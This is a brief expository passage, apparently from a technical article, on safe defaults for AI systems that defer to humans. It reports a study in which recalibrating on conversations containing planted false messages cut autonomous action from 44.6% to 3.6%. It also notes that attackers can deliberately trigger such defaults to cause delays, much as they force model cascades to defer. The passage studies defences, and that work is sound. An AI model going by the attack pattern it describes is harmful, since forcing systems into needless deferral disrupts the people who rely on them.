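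A safe default can sharply reduce how often a system acts on its own. Hu and Su restored coverage by recalibrating on conversations that contained the false messages, but the prediction sets became so large that the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under its original calibration without an attack. An attacker who wants delays can also exploit such a default by triggering it, much as attackers exploit a model cascade by forcing it to defer. An invoice can usually wait a day for a clerk, but a car in fast traffic can't simply stop whenever its sensors fail to confirm that the road is clear. Its designers may need a default such as slowing down while the sensors take more readings.
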